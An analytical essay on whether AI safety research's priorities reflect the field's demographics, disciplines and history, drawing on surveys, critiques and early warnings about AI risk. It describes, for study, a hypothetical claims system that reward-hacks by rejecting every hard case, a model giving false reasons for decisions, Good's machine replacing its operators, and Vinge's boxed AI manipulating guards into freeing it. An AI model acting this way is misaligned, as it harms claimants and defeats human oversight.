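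5. Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. That definition covers misalignment but not the deliberate use of AI to seize power.

Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy as related problems outside their list, and said that research on them was urgent. They also avoided the philosophers' extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to speculative and imprecise discussions. Their focus on accidents was therefore an explicit division of labour, but later researchers who started from the five problems inherited the same limit.

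"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and checking whether its confidence estimates stayed accurate on noisy or accented speech. The paper framed accents as a difference between training data and test data. An AI ethics researcher looking at the same errors would probably ask whose accents the standard recordings had left out.

### One failure, four descriptions

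Suppose a government office trains an AI system to decide benefit claims. The office scores the system on how many claims it closes within a week without paying anyone who is ineligible. Of 1,000 claims, 800 are simple. The other 200 come from people with irregular earnings or missing papers, 150 of whom are entitled to the money. Checking a hard claim takes weeks, while rejecting it takes a second and can't produce a wrongful payment. The system therefore learns to reject all 200 and gets a perfect score.

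A machine-learning researcher would call this reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to penalise wrongful rejections, but that requires finding out which rejections were wrong. She might study how to do this without investigating every hard claim, for example by having caseworkers investigate 20 of them and training a second model to predict what they would have found in the other 180.

A safety engineer would start from the hazard, a family losing the income it lives on. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. On this view, a reliable component is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. Pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they also have live measurements and training, while a very accurate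 face recogniser can help someone persecute a minority. The engineer would ask why nothing between the model's decision and the missed payment caught the mistake. She might study interim payments, or caseworkers with the time and authority to overrule the model.

An economist would read the contract. If the office pays a software company for each closed claim and charges nothing for errors, the company has no reason to fix the fault even after finding it. The economist might propose deducting money for every rejection that claimants overturn on appeal, but would then worry that the company could save money by making appeals difficult.

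A lawyer would ask whether the office had a duty to consider each claim on its facts and to give reasons. They would study remedies such as deadlines, legal aid, and payments to claimants while they wait for an appeal.

These descriptions are compatible, and the remedies support one another. Successful appeals, for instance, would show the machine-learning researcher which rejections were wrong. But if the minister wanted to cut spending and chose the metric because it would reject hard cases, the system would be doing what its designer intended. There would then be no accident, as *Concrete Problems* defines the term, for the machine-learning researcher to prevent. The lawyer would still see a breach of duty, and the engineer a family without income. A field made up only of machine-learning researchers could easily overlook this version of the case, whatever their gender or nationality.

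### The critics' proposals

Some critics accepted the field's goal and wanted more disciplines to work on it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, considered debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Irving and Askell suspected it would correct the biases of good judges and amplify those of bad ones, and nobody knew whether most people were good or bad judges. They proposed experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge, because AI systems were then too weak to debate questions about values. They thought most AI safety researchers lacked the background to design such experiments, and called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who had it.

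They wrote mainly about aligning AI with one person's values, because that was already hard enough. They planned for social scientists to help answer the field's existing question. Other critics asked whether it was the right question.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched three of the five problems to real failures. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help. When a breakthrough drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, the system didn't adjust, because the evidence included only four lung cancer patients. No doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient. In another case, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman while its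 operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards what operators had been doing but rarely did, and American investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, test their ideas about safety against real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. The cases support the first two recommendations well, but they are weaker evidence for the broader claim that technology is rarely the main cause of such failures, because there are only a handful of them. Uber's software had also failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing, so either a better model or better managers might have saved her.

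Andrus and colleagues compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields. They argued that each had organised itself around a danger from its own history: extinction for AI safety, inequality for research on fair machine learning, and accidents for robotics. They warned all three about five "traps" that other scholars had described, which are easy to find in the benefits office:

- The framing trap is to study the model and leave out the appeals office.
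- The portability trap is to reuse a model that a bank built for loans.
- The formalism trap is to equate fairness with an error rate, when claimants also want someone to hear their case.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people react, for example by no longer applying.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that software should be deciding claims at all.

They proposed training graduate students in something like a law school's legal clinic, serving real clients over a long period under a professor's supervision. A student who had spent a year helping claimants with their appeals would probably notice most of these traps without needing a list of them.

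In 2023 Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former White House science adviser, brought the criticism to a wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal *Science*. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson called the technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

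Others thought that broadening the field would only blur it. The investor Mike Solana told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing the end of civilisation is obviously different from getting more Muslim women into AI-generated pictures. He is right that these are different problems, but preventing a catastrophe may still require knowledge of how companies and governments behave.

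### What happened afterwards

Laboratories acted on the call for social scientists, though on a small scale. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell reported a first workshop at Stanford and a plan to hire social scientists full time. Such jobs seem to have remained rare, and to have suited anthropologists and lawyers less well than psychologists who could program. Technical agendas also broadened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that extended safety to monitoring and effects on wider systems.

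By 2025 the range of professions was much wider, with almost half of the jobs in that year's tally in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Published research changed less, and the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count still relied almost entirely on automated metrics, although policy researchers often publish elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by 96 experts, shows a similar split. Its broad list of risks included job losses, market concentration, privacy and damage to the environment. But Dobbe points out that the chapters on reducing those risks dealt mostly with technical methods. The report defined an AI system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, which leaves out the people who use it. It did recommend system safety approaches, but not in its executive summary. Dobbe has spent years promoting system safety and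 may give such omissions more weight than other readers would, but the report did add new risks without adding many new kinds of remedy.

Critics continue to propose remedies from other disciplines. Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, where staff can report mistakes that almost caused a crash. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* questions whether AI should be seen as an autonomous agent. If a model is more like a library or a market, researchers should ask who supplies its contents and who controls access to it before they study its goals.

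### Why researchers study models in isolation

Leaving out context can make a problem solvable. A robot that paints and a robot that cleans should both avoid knocking over furniture, so Amodei and colleagues hoped that one solution to side effects would work for many tasks. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always need some abstraction, but they ask researchers to choose it carefully and explain it to the people it affects.

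Formal definitions also expose mistakes that a general principle can hide. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an AI system's influence over the world, using an existing measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. They noticed that a button that cuts power to a million homes would count as just one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone wrote down an agent's every move, the agent would get the maximum score while affecting almost nobody. A policy paper that simply recommended less influence would probably not have revealed either fault.

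Older safety methods also don't always transfer to machine learning. By 2016 engineers had mathematically verified the American collision avoidance system for aircraft, but Amodei and colleagues thought such verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. Better institutions may not help much if the fault lies inside the model. If the benefits system gave plausible but false reasons for its rejections, appeal officers who read them would uphold bad decisions, and someone would need tools to find out how the model had really decided.

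Dobbe argues that nobody can make any claim about safety without knowing the context in which a model operates. This goes too far, because a model that can't explain how to make a nerve agent is safer in that respect almost anywhere. His argument is stronger for the benefits system, where the same wrongful rejection might mean a day's delay for one family and the loss of a home for another, depending on how quickly the office hears appeals.

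Calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can also be criticized as vague. Roytburg and Miller describe the worry that such calls give engineers nothing specific to build. That is a fair criticism of a slogan, but a specific requirement, such as a right to appeal within 14 days, is as precise as any objective function.

### Discipline or demographics

Discipline explains the form of the agenda better than demographics does. Someone who works with objective functions every day would see a harmful incentive as reward hacking, and nothing about being male or American would lead a person to that concept. Dobbe also finds it understandable that computer scientists used the tools of their own discipline. Discipline also explains why the risks in the 2025 report came from all over society while the remedies came mostly from engineering.

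Academic discipline explains much less about which danger the field put first. Research on fair machine learning also grew out of computer science and uses objective functions and benchmarks, yet it made inequality its central concern. Something else must have led one group of computer scientists to focus on extinction and another on discrimination. Demographics, what each group had read, or who funded its work could be part of the reason. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that much safety research comes from AI companies or from non-profits with effective altruist funding, so a researcher's discipline, employer and funder tend to go together.

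Discipline and demographics also overlap, as they did among the applicants to MATS, so reading research agendas can't separate their effects. Researchers might be able to separate them by giving the benefits case to male and female computer scientists and lawyers and comparing the remedies they propose. If the women in computer science answered like the men in their field, training would be the more likely explanation.

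## Surveys of experts and the public

Surveys can show which AI risks different groups think matter most. The composition argument depends on those groups ranking the risks differently, not just on one group being more worried than another. Suppose a man rates his worry about misalignment at 5 out of 10 and about surveillance at 4, and a woman rates hers at 8 and 7. She is much more worried than he is, but both rank misalignment first, so a laboratory that replaced him with her might go on studying the same things.

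### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

For severity, the experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if governments and companies made no further effort to reduce the risk. These five risks had the highest average severity:

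| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

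The five scores are too close for their order to mean much. But power centralization also ranked high on a separate question, which asked the whole panel to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. It was picked by 23.5%, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). If the experts had picked at random, at most 12.5% would have picked each risk.

Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe, while three were in Latin America and two in Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel. This mostly Western, mostly male group still put concentrated power near the top of its list, which is evidence against the idea that such people fail to see the danger.

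However, the panel was much broader than the AI safety field. It included risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers and specialists in AI ethics. Only nine members said they worked for a leading AI developer. If AI safety researchers neglect concentrated power because they come from a narrow range of disciplines, a panel drawn from a wider range might still rank that risk highly.

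The category also covers more than a small group gaining lasting, unchecked control. Its full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes greater social inequality. An expert could choose it because a few technology companies might become enormously rich. Catastrophic harm could mean permanent authoritarian rule or a loss of more than $100 billion, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship.

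Misalignment was not among the five most severe risks, but the experts who rated it gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, close to the figure for power centralization. The two estimates come from different but possibly overlapping groups, since 125 experts claimed knowledge of misalignment and 80 of power centralization. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Their definition of dangerous capabilities also includes harm from misaligned systems, so someone worried about an AI system escaping human control could reasonably have chosen either category.

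The study doesn't report whether men and women, or people from different regions, ranked the risks differently. Its supplementary files give the panel's makeup but no results by gender, region or employer. The results website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lets readers explore the judgements by the sector or type of organisation at risk, not by who made them.

Even with such a breakdown, the groups would be small. If about a quarter of the panel's 71 women named power centralization as a top concern, the margin of error would be around ten percentage points, so researchers could detect only a large difference from the men. They could learn almost nothing from the panel's two African experts about how African experts in general rank the risks.

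### Gender and employment

A larger survey does compare men and women. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers that the Pew Research Center collected in 2024 from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. Most of them probably did not work on AI safety.

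Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected this. Female experts were also more likely than male experts to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (67% vs. 54%).

These are large differences, but female experts were still three times as likely as women in general to be optimistic. People who like AI may be more likely to work in the field, or people who work in the field may grow to like AI as they learn more. Either way, a woman who joins an AI laboratory is unlikely to share the average woman's views on AI.

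The clearest difference in ranking was between experts and the public. Among experts, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, but only 25% were highly concerned about job losses. Among the public, the figures were 55% and 56%. This supports the idea that a profession's priorities can differ from those of the people its work affects.

The survey doesn't show which group is right. The experts may know more about what AI can do in a workplace, or they may worry less because they expect to keep their own jobs. About three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public.

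Experts' trust in AI companies also varies by employer. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This 21-point gap is almost as large as the gap between men and women in optimism, and it is more obviously connected to concentrated power. A researcher who trusts AI companies has less reason to study what they might do with control over a very capable system. But people who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities, so the survey can't show that working for a company changes anyone's views.

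The experts thought AI's designers took some groups' views into account better than others'. Three-quarters said designers took men's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, and 44% said the same about women's. About three-quarters said this about White adults' views, and half said it about Asian adults'. TheHub.news puts the figures at 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults. Female experts were far less likely than male experts to think designers took women's perspectives into account, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

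These answers are impressions of how designers behave, and they may be wrong. They also concern AI design in general, so they are better evidence about whose values a model reflects than about which dangers safety researchers study. Too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their answers separately, though they are among the people best placed to say whether designers had overlooked them.

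### The white male effect

Psychologists noticed similar differences in attitudes to other dangers long before they asked about AI. In a survey published in 1994 by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz, White American men rated environmental and health hazards as less serious than White women and people of other races did. Researchers call this the white male effect. Most of it came from roughly 30% of the White men, who thought the risks were very small. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and to trust experts and authorities more.

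One explanation, proposed by Dan Kahan and colleagues in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), is that people resist evidence of danger when it threatens an activity that gives them standing in their community. A factory owner whose neighbours admire him for building a business stands to lose their respect as well as money if they come to see factories as a menace. In the researchers' American survey, the White men who were most dismissive of environmental risks favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation.

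AI safety researchers are mostly men, and they are unusually worried about AI. A careless application of the white male effect would predict little worry in a field with many White men. The researchers' worldview may explain the difference, since it has little in common with that of the men who produced the effect in the American surveys. Berg and colleagues found that about 55% of the alignment researchers in their survey called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four of roughly 125 called themselves conservative. The respondents generally placed little value on tradition and authority, and more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

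Researchers' personality and moral values also helped predict their positions on alignment. A statistical model that Berg and colleagues trained on these traits did significantly better than chance on many questions. How much a person valued liberty was the most informative trait for predicting support for a pause. The analysis was exploratory and used a small sample, but it suggests that surveys that record only gender and nationality will miss important differences.

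Concern about AI varies by country. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. If recruits resembled their compatriots, an AI safety field that recruited from Brazil might therefore be more concerned about AI than one that recruited from South Korea.

Experts trained in different regions have also disagreed about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The survey predates modern chatbots, so neither forecast is a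 good guide to what researchers think now.

Beliefs about when very capable AI will arrive could affect the research agenda, since someone who expects it soon has more reason to study it now. But two researchers who both expect such systems within ten years could still disagree about whether the systems or their owners are the greater danger, and therefore about which risk to study.

### Knowing the arguments

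People may also rank risks differently because they have read different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety and machine learning. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. For example, a system that books flights and one that proves theorems would both fail if somebody unplugged them.

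According to Field's table of results, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field describes two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a tool that its users can always turn off and another in which it is an agent that may resist control.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Reading about instrumental convergence might persuade people that AI is dangerous, or people who already think so might be more likely to read about it. The second explanation would apply to any specialist subject. People who know a lot about asteroid impacts are probably more worried about them than average, but that doesn't show that other people are less worried because they know less.

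Unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary also didn't stop experts from being concerned. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so some must have agreed with both statements.

Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was based. About 10% of the people he emailed took part, and those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been the most willing to answer.

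Field surveyed experts to learn why they believe or doubt that AI systems could escape control. Someone who knows every concept listed in his survey might never have thought about how a government could use an obedient AI system to stay in power. Knowing the arguments made in AI safety could therefore make people more concerned about misalignment without making them better at comparing it with other risks.

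### Ranking a risk and working on it

Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers generally disagreed that current research agendas cover the plausible approaches to alignment, or that the field is on course to solve the problem in time. In written comments, some described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

Yet when the same researchers rated lines of work, they were most enthusiastic about testing models' abilities and about interpretability, both of which are already popular. Berg and colleagues suspect that these topics appeal because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. The company behind the survey, AE Studio, itself pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so it has an interest in finding that such approaches exist. Its question was also about gaps within alignment research, so a researcher could say that the field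 has missed many approaches and still believe that alignment should get all the funding.

A ranking of risks can't show what people would do with a grant. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was, but not how easy it would be to reduce. A machine-learning graduate might consider concentrated power the greatest danger from AI and still study interpretability, because she knows how to do it, her supervisor can help and several laboratories will hire her afterwards. This may partly explain why few people seem to work on concentrated power, although nearly a quarter of the Delphi panel named it as a top concern.

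A better survey would record researchers' backgrounds and employers, ask them to rank the risks, and check two years later what they had published. If men and women ranked the risks differently but published about the same ones, changing who gets hired would probably do less for a neglected risk than paying people to study it.

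## How AI existential risk came to be noticed

Defenders of the field's unusual makeup can turn the critics' argument around by saying that a more representative field would probably have missed the danger that advanced AI could end human life. They say that academic AI researchers ignored this danger for decades, until a few outsiders on the internet took it seriously. These outsiders enjoyed speculative arguments and didn't much care whether respectable people laughed at them. They came first from mailing lists about transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds), then from blogs about how to reason well, and later from effective altruism.

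### Scientists who saw the danger first

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins a timeline of ideas about AI risk in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines gained supremacy. Novelists later worked out many of the details. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) described misalignment almost seventy years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the story, machines with orders to guard people from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists.

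Several eminent scientists also warned of the danger. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Turing added that humanity would feel humbled even if it could still switch the machines off. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

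The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service when he gave a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted an "explosion" of progress once a machine could design better machines. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

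Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is more famous and more hopeful. Good claims in the opening sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. By 1970 he was explaining why people couldn't rely on switching it off. The machine could recommend older men as its operators, because they wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots.

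So people did not have to be outsiders to notice the risk. But these warnings did not produce a field. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Good spent most of his career on statistics. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the problem, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Apparently nobody founded a lasting association for another thirty years.

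AI researchers had some good reasons not to study the subject. They had no machine on which to test a safeguard, and a scientist who had heard thirty years of failed forecasts of advanced AI could reasonably ignore new ones. I. J. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000.

Other researchers understood the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence. But he thought a culture had to grow quickly to survive asteroids and deadly viruses, and so had little choice but to build the machines. Some founders of academic AI had also written about machines surpassing humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who both attended the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, among the earlier writers on the subject.

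### From mailing lists to a bestseller

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He said superhuman intelligence could cause human extinction and doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led them to set him free.

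Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. His complaint is fair to the 1965 passage he quoted, but not to what Good said in 1959 and 1970. Apparently even someone deeply interested in the subject could miss earlier work on it, because no community was keeping track of that work.

The internet made such a community possible. In 1991 the Extropians, a group of transhumanists optimistic about technology, started a mailing list. Good had mentioned the danger in occasional papers, but people on a mailing list could answer one another every day for years without a grant or a journal's approval. According to Muehlhauser, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed ideas from the list's discussions in their published work.

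But these outsiders didn't all see the danger at first. Yudkowsky, who had taught himself instead of going to high school or university, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon came to fear that such a system might destroy humanity, and his "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) dealt with how to design its goals. He also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", after his scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. The list was meant for people who were no longer shocked by the most extreme ideas, so it openly selected for temperament.

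The Singularity Institute also explained that an AI system could endanger people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. Yudkowsky made a similar case in a chapter of a 2008 academic book on global catastrophes.

In 2009, a panel of leading computer scientists considered the risk as part of a study of AI's long-term future. The panel was convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers. Most members thought the risk remote. They were sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively or that people would lose control of it on a large scale, though they favoured more research on making complex systems predictable.

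Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. He had co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998, but he was also a professor at Oxford, so he could present the outsiders' ideas with academic credentials. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, says the book brought these worries from rationalist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list and partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, joined the heads of leading AI companies in signing a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

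AI also improved enormously between 2009 and 2023. Some of the scientists who changed their minds may have been persuaded by chatbots rather than Bostrom, and might have become worried even if the mailing lists had never existed. In that case, the outsiders gave the field a head start of perhaps ten or fifteen years. That could still be very valuable if the work takes a long time, but it is a smaller contribution than noticing a risk that everyone else would have missed.

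### Counting the misses

A group that likes speculative ideas will probably find more real dangers than a cautious group, but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a speculative group warns of 50 neglected dangers, two of them real, while a cautious group warns of five, one of them real. The speculative group finds twice as many real dangers, but only 4% of its warnings are right, compared with 20% of the cautious group's. The speculative group's value therefore depends on whether anyone can weed out its 48 false alarms without much effort, and people who look only at AI risk will overlook those false alarms.

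Similar communities also had failures. Enthusiasts for space colonies founded the L5 Society in 1975 and adopted the slogan "L5 in '95", after the point in the Moon's orbit where they hoped to live. Many Extropians expected tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and some feared that runaway copies would consume the living world. Eric Drexler, who had made that fear famous, co-wrote a paper in 2004 saying that nobody needed to build such self-copying machines. It would be hard to count all of the Extropians' right and wrong predictions, because subscribers to their mailing list agreed to keep its early discussions private.

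The people who founded AI safety also made mistakes about AI itself. The Singularity Institute suspected that building AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight and that faster hardware wouldn't solve. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that developers have since come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. It also credits Paul Christiano, a later alignment researcher, with predicting a more gradual rise in AI's abilities than Yudkowsky expected. A group can be right that a danger deserves attention but wrong about how it will arise, which matters when deciding what to study.

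It is also too early to call the original warning correct. Wider acceptance shows that many experts now think the risk deserves attention, not that the catastrophe will happen. Even if the warning is correct, that is little evidence about dangers the same people never considered. The Extropians' interest in superhuman minds prepared them to think of an AI system escaping control, but not necessarily of a government misusing an obedient one.

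### Demographics or temperament

The early history gives little reason to think that being male, white or American helped anyone notice the risk. Most computer scientists in the 1990s had the same demographic background as the Extropians, but few of them worked on the risk. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If prosperous white men also rank it last, something other than demographics must distinguish the ones who worked on it.

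Temperament, reading and access to the same forums are better candidate explanations for who noticed the risk. Wilks notes that superintelligent machines had long been a staple of science fiction, and Vinge thought science fiction writers were perhaps the first people whose work was affected by the idea. Someone who had read many novels about thinking machines would find Good's argument less absurd than a colleague who had read none.

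Forums could produce a narrow field even if the idea appealed to all kinds of people. In 1991, most people with internet access were at universities, government laboratories or technology companies in rich countries. A woman in Lagos who loved speculative arguments and had read the same novels could not easily have joined the list.

Everyone on Muehlhauser's timeline before 1993 is a man, but the timeline starts too late to include Mary Shelley. In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he is making for his creature because he fears that their descendants could threaten humanity's survival. This is much the same as the worry about AI, although the creature isn't a machine.

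The defenders' argument therefore supports keeping people who take strange ideas seriously, but not keeping the field's present demographics. An AI safety organisation could recruit more women and more Nigerians who enjoy speculative arguments without losing this openness to strange ideas. It would lose more of it by hiring only people who never say anything embarrassing, even if they came from many countries.

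Whether it took an unusual community to notice AI existential risk can't be settled from a single case. To test the claim, historians would need to study other dangers that experts had ignored, such as asbestos or antibiotic resistance, and record who first pursued each one. They would also need to include warnings that turned out to be wrong. The history of AI risk does at least show that a narrow group can notice something important.

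### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres interpret the same history much more darkly. Their 2024 paper groups seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon), cosmism (a vision of humanity spreading through space and transforming itself), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, has a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* that presents their thesis that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, is rooted in eugenics.

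*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. In their account, early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other TESCREAL movements inherited its ideas and many of its members. Gebru and Torres say these movements promise paradise while warning of apocalypse, are preoccupied with intelligence, and share the early eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes. They also object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that talk of extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for harms they are already causing.

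The history gives the critique some support. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and in 2023 he apologised for a racist email he sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. The list's tolerance for shocking ideas helped its members discuss extinction, but it may also have kept the group narrow, because people offended by such remarks had good reason to leave.

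But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. Turing and Wiener warned about machines before most of the seven movements existed. Even if Gebru and Torres are completely right about the mailing lists, an AI system might still escape human control.

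Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label hides large differences. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, and many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because someone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan concedes that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange.

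That concession matters more to the question of agenda bias than the dispute over eugenics does. People who think intelligence is the main source of power will naturally worry about a machine more intelligent than they are, and may worry less about a mediocre politician who controls an army. Gebru and Torres's point about the preoccupation with intelligence therefore suggests where to look for a gap in the research, even if their history can't show how large it is.

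*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports another explanation, which AI ethics researchers offer as a criticism of the AI safety camp. They say elites are drawn to extinction risk because it is one of the few harms from AI likely to reach them. This may help explain why some wealthy people give money to prevent extinction, but it can't explain why equally privileged professors ignored the risk for decades.

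### Whether the movement needs "normies"

Traits that help a group notice a danger may make the group worse at persuading other people to act. Transformer argues that AI safety now needs "normies", meaning ordinary people outside the field. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts, the most common complaints about the community were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular.

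The article recommends starting with what already worries people, such as jobs, surveillance and their children's use of chatbots. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, says that the people a problem affects most will fight hardest. Even Yudkowsky, who long treated persuading the general public as a distraction, now campaigns publicly.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement might drop existential risk to keep its supporters together, and could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Seismic's poll gives some support to his concern, since a coalition that simply followed public opinion would put extinction last. But the same poll supports the case for a popular movement, because a cause that ranks last everywhere will probably need allies to get into legislation at all.

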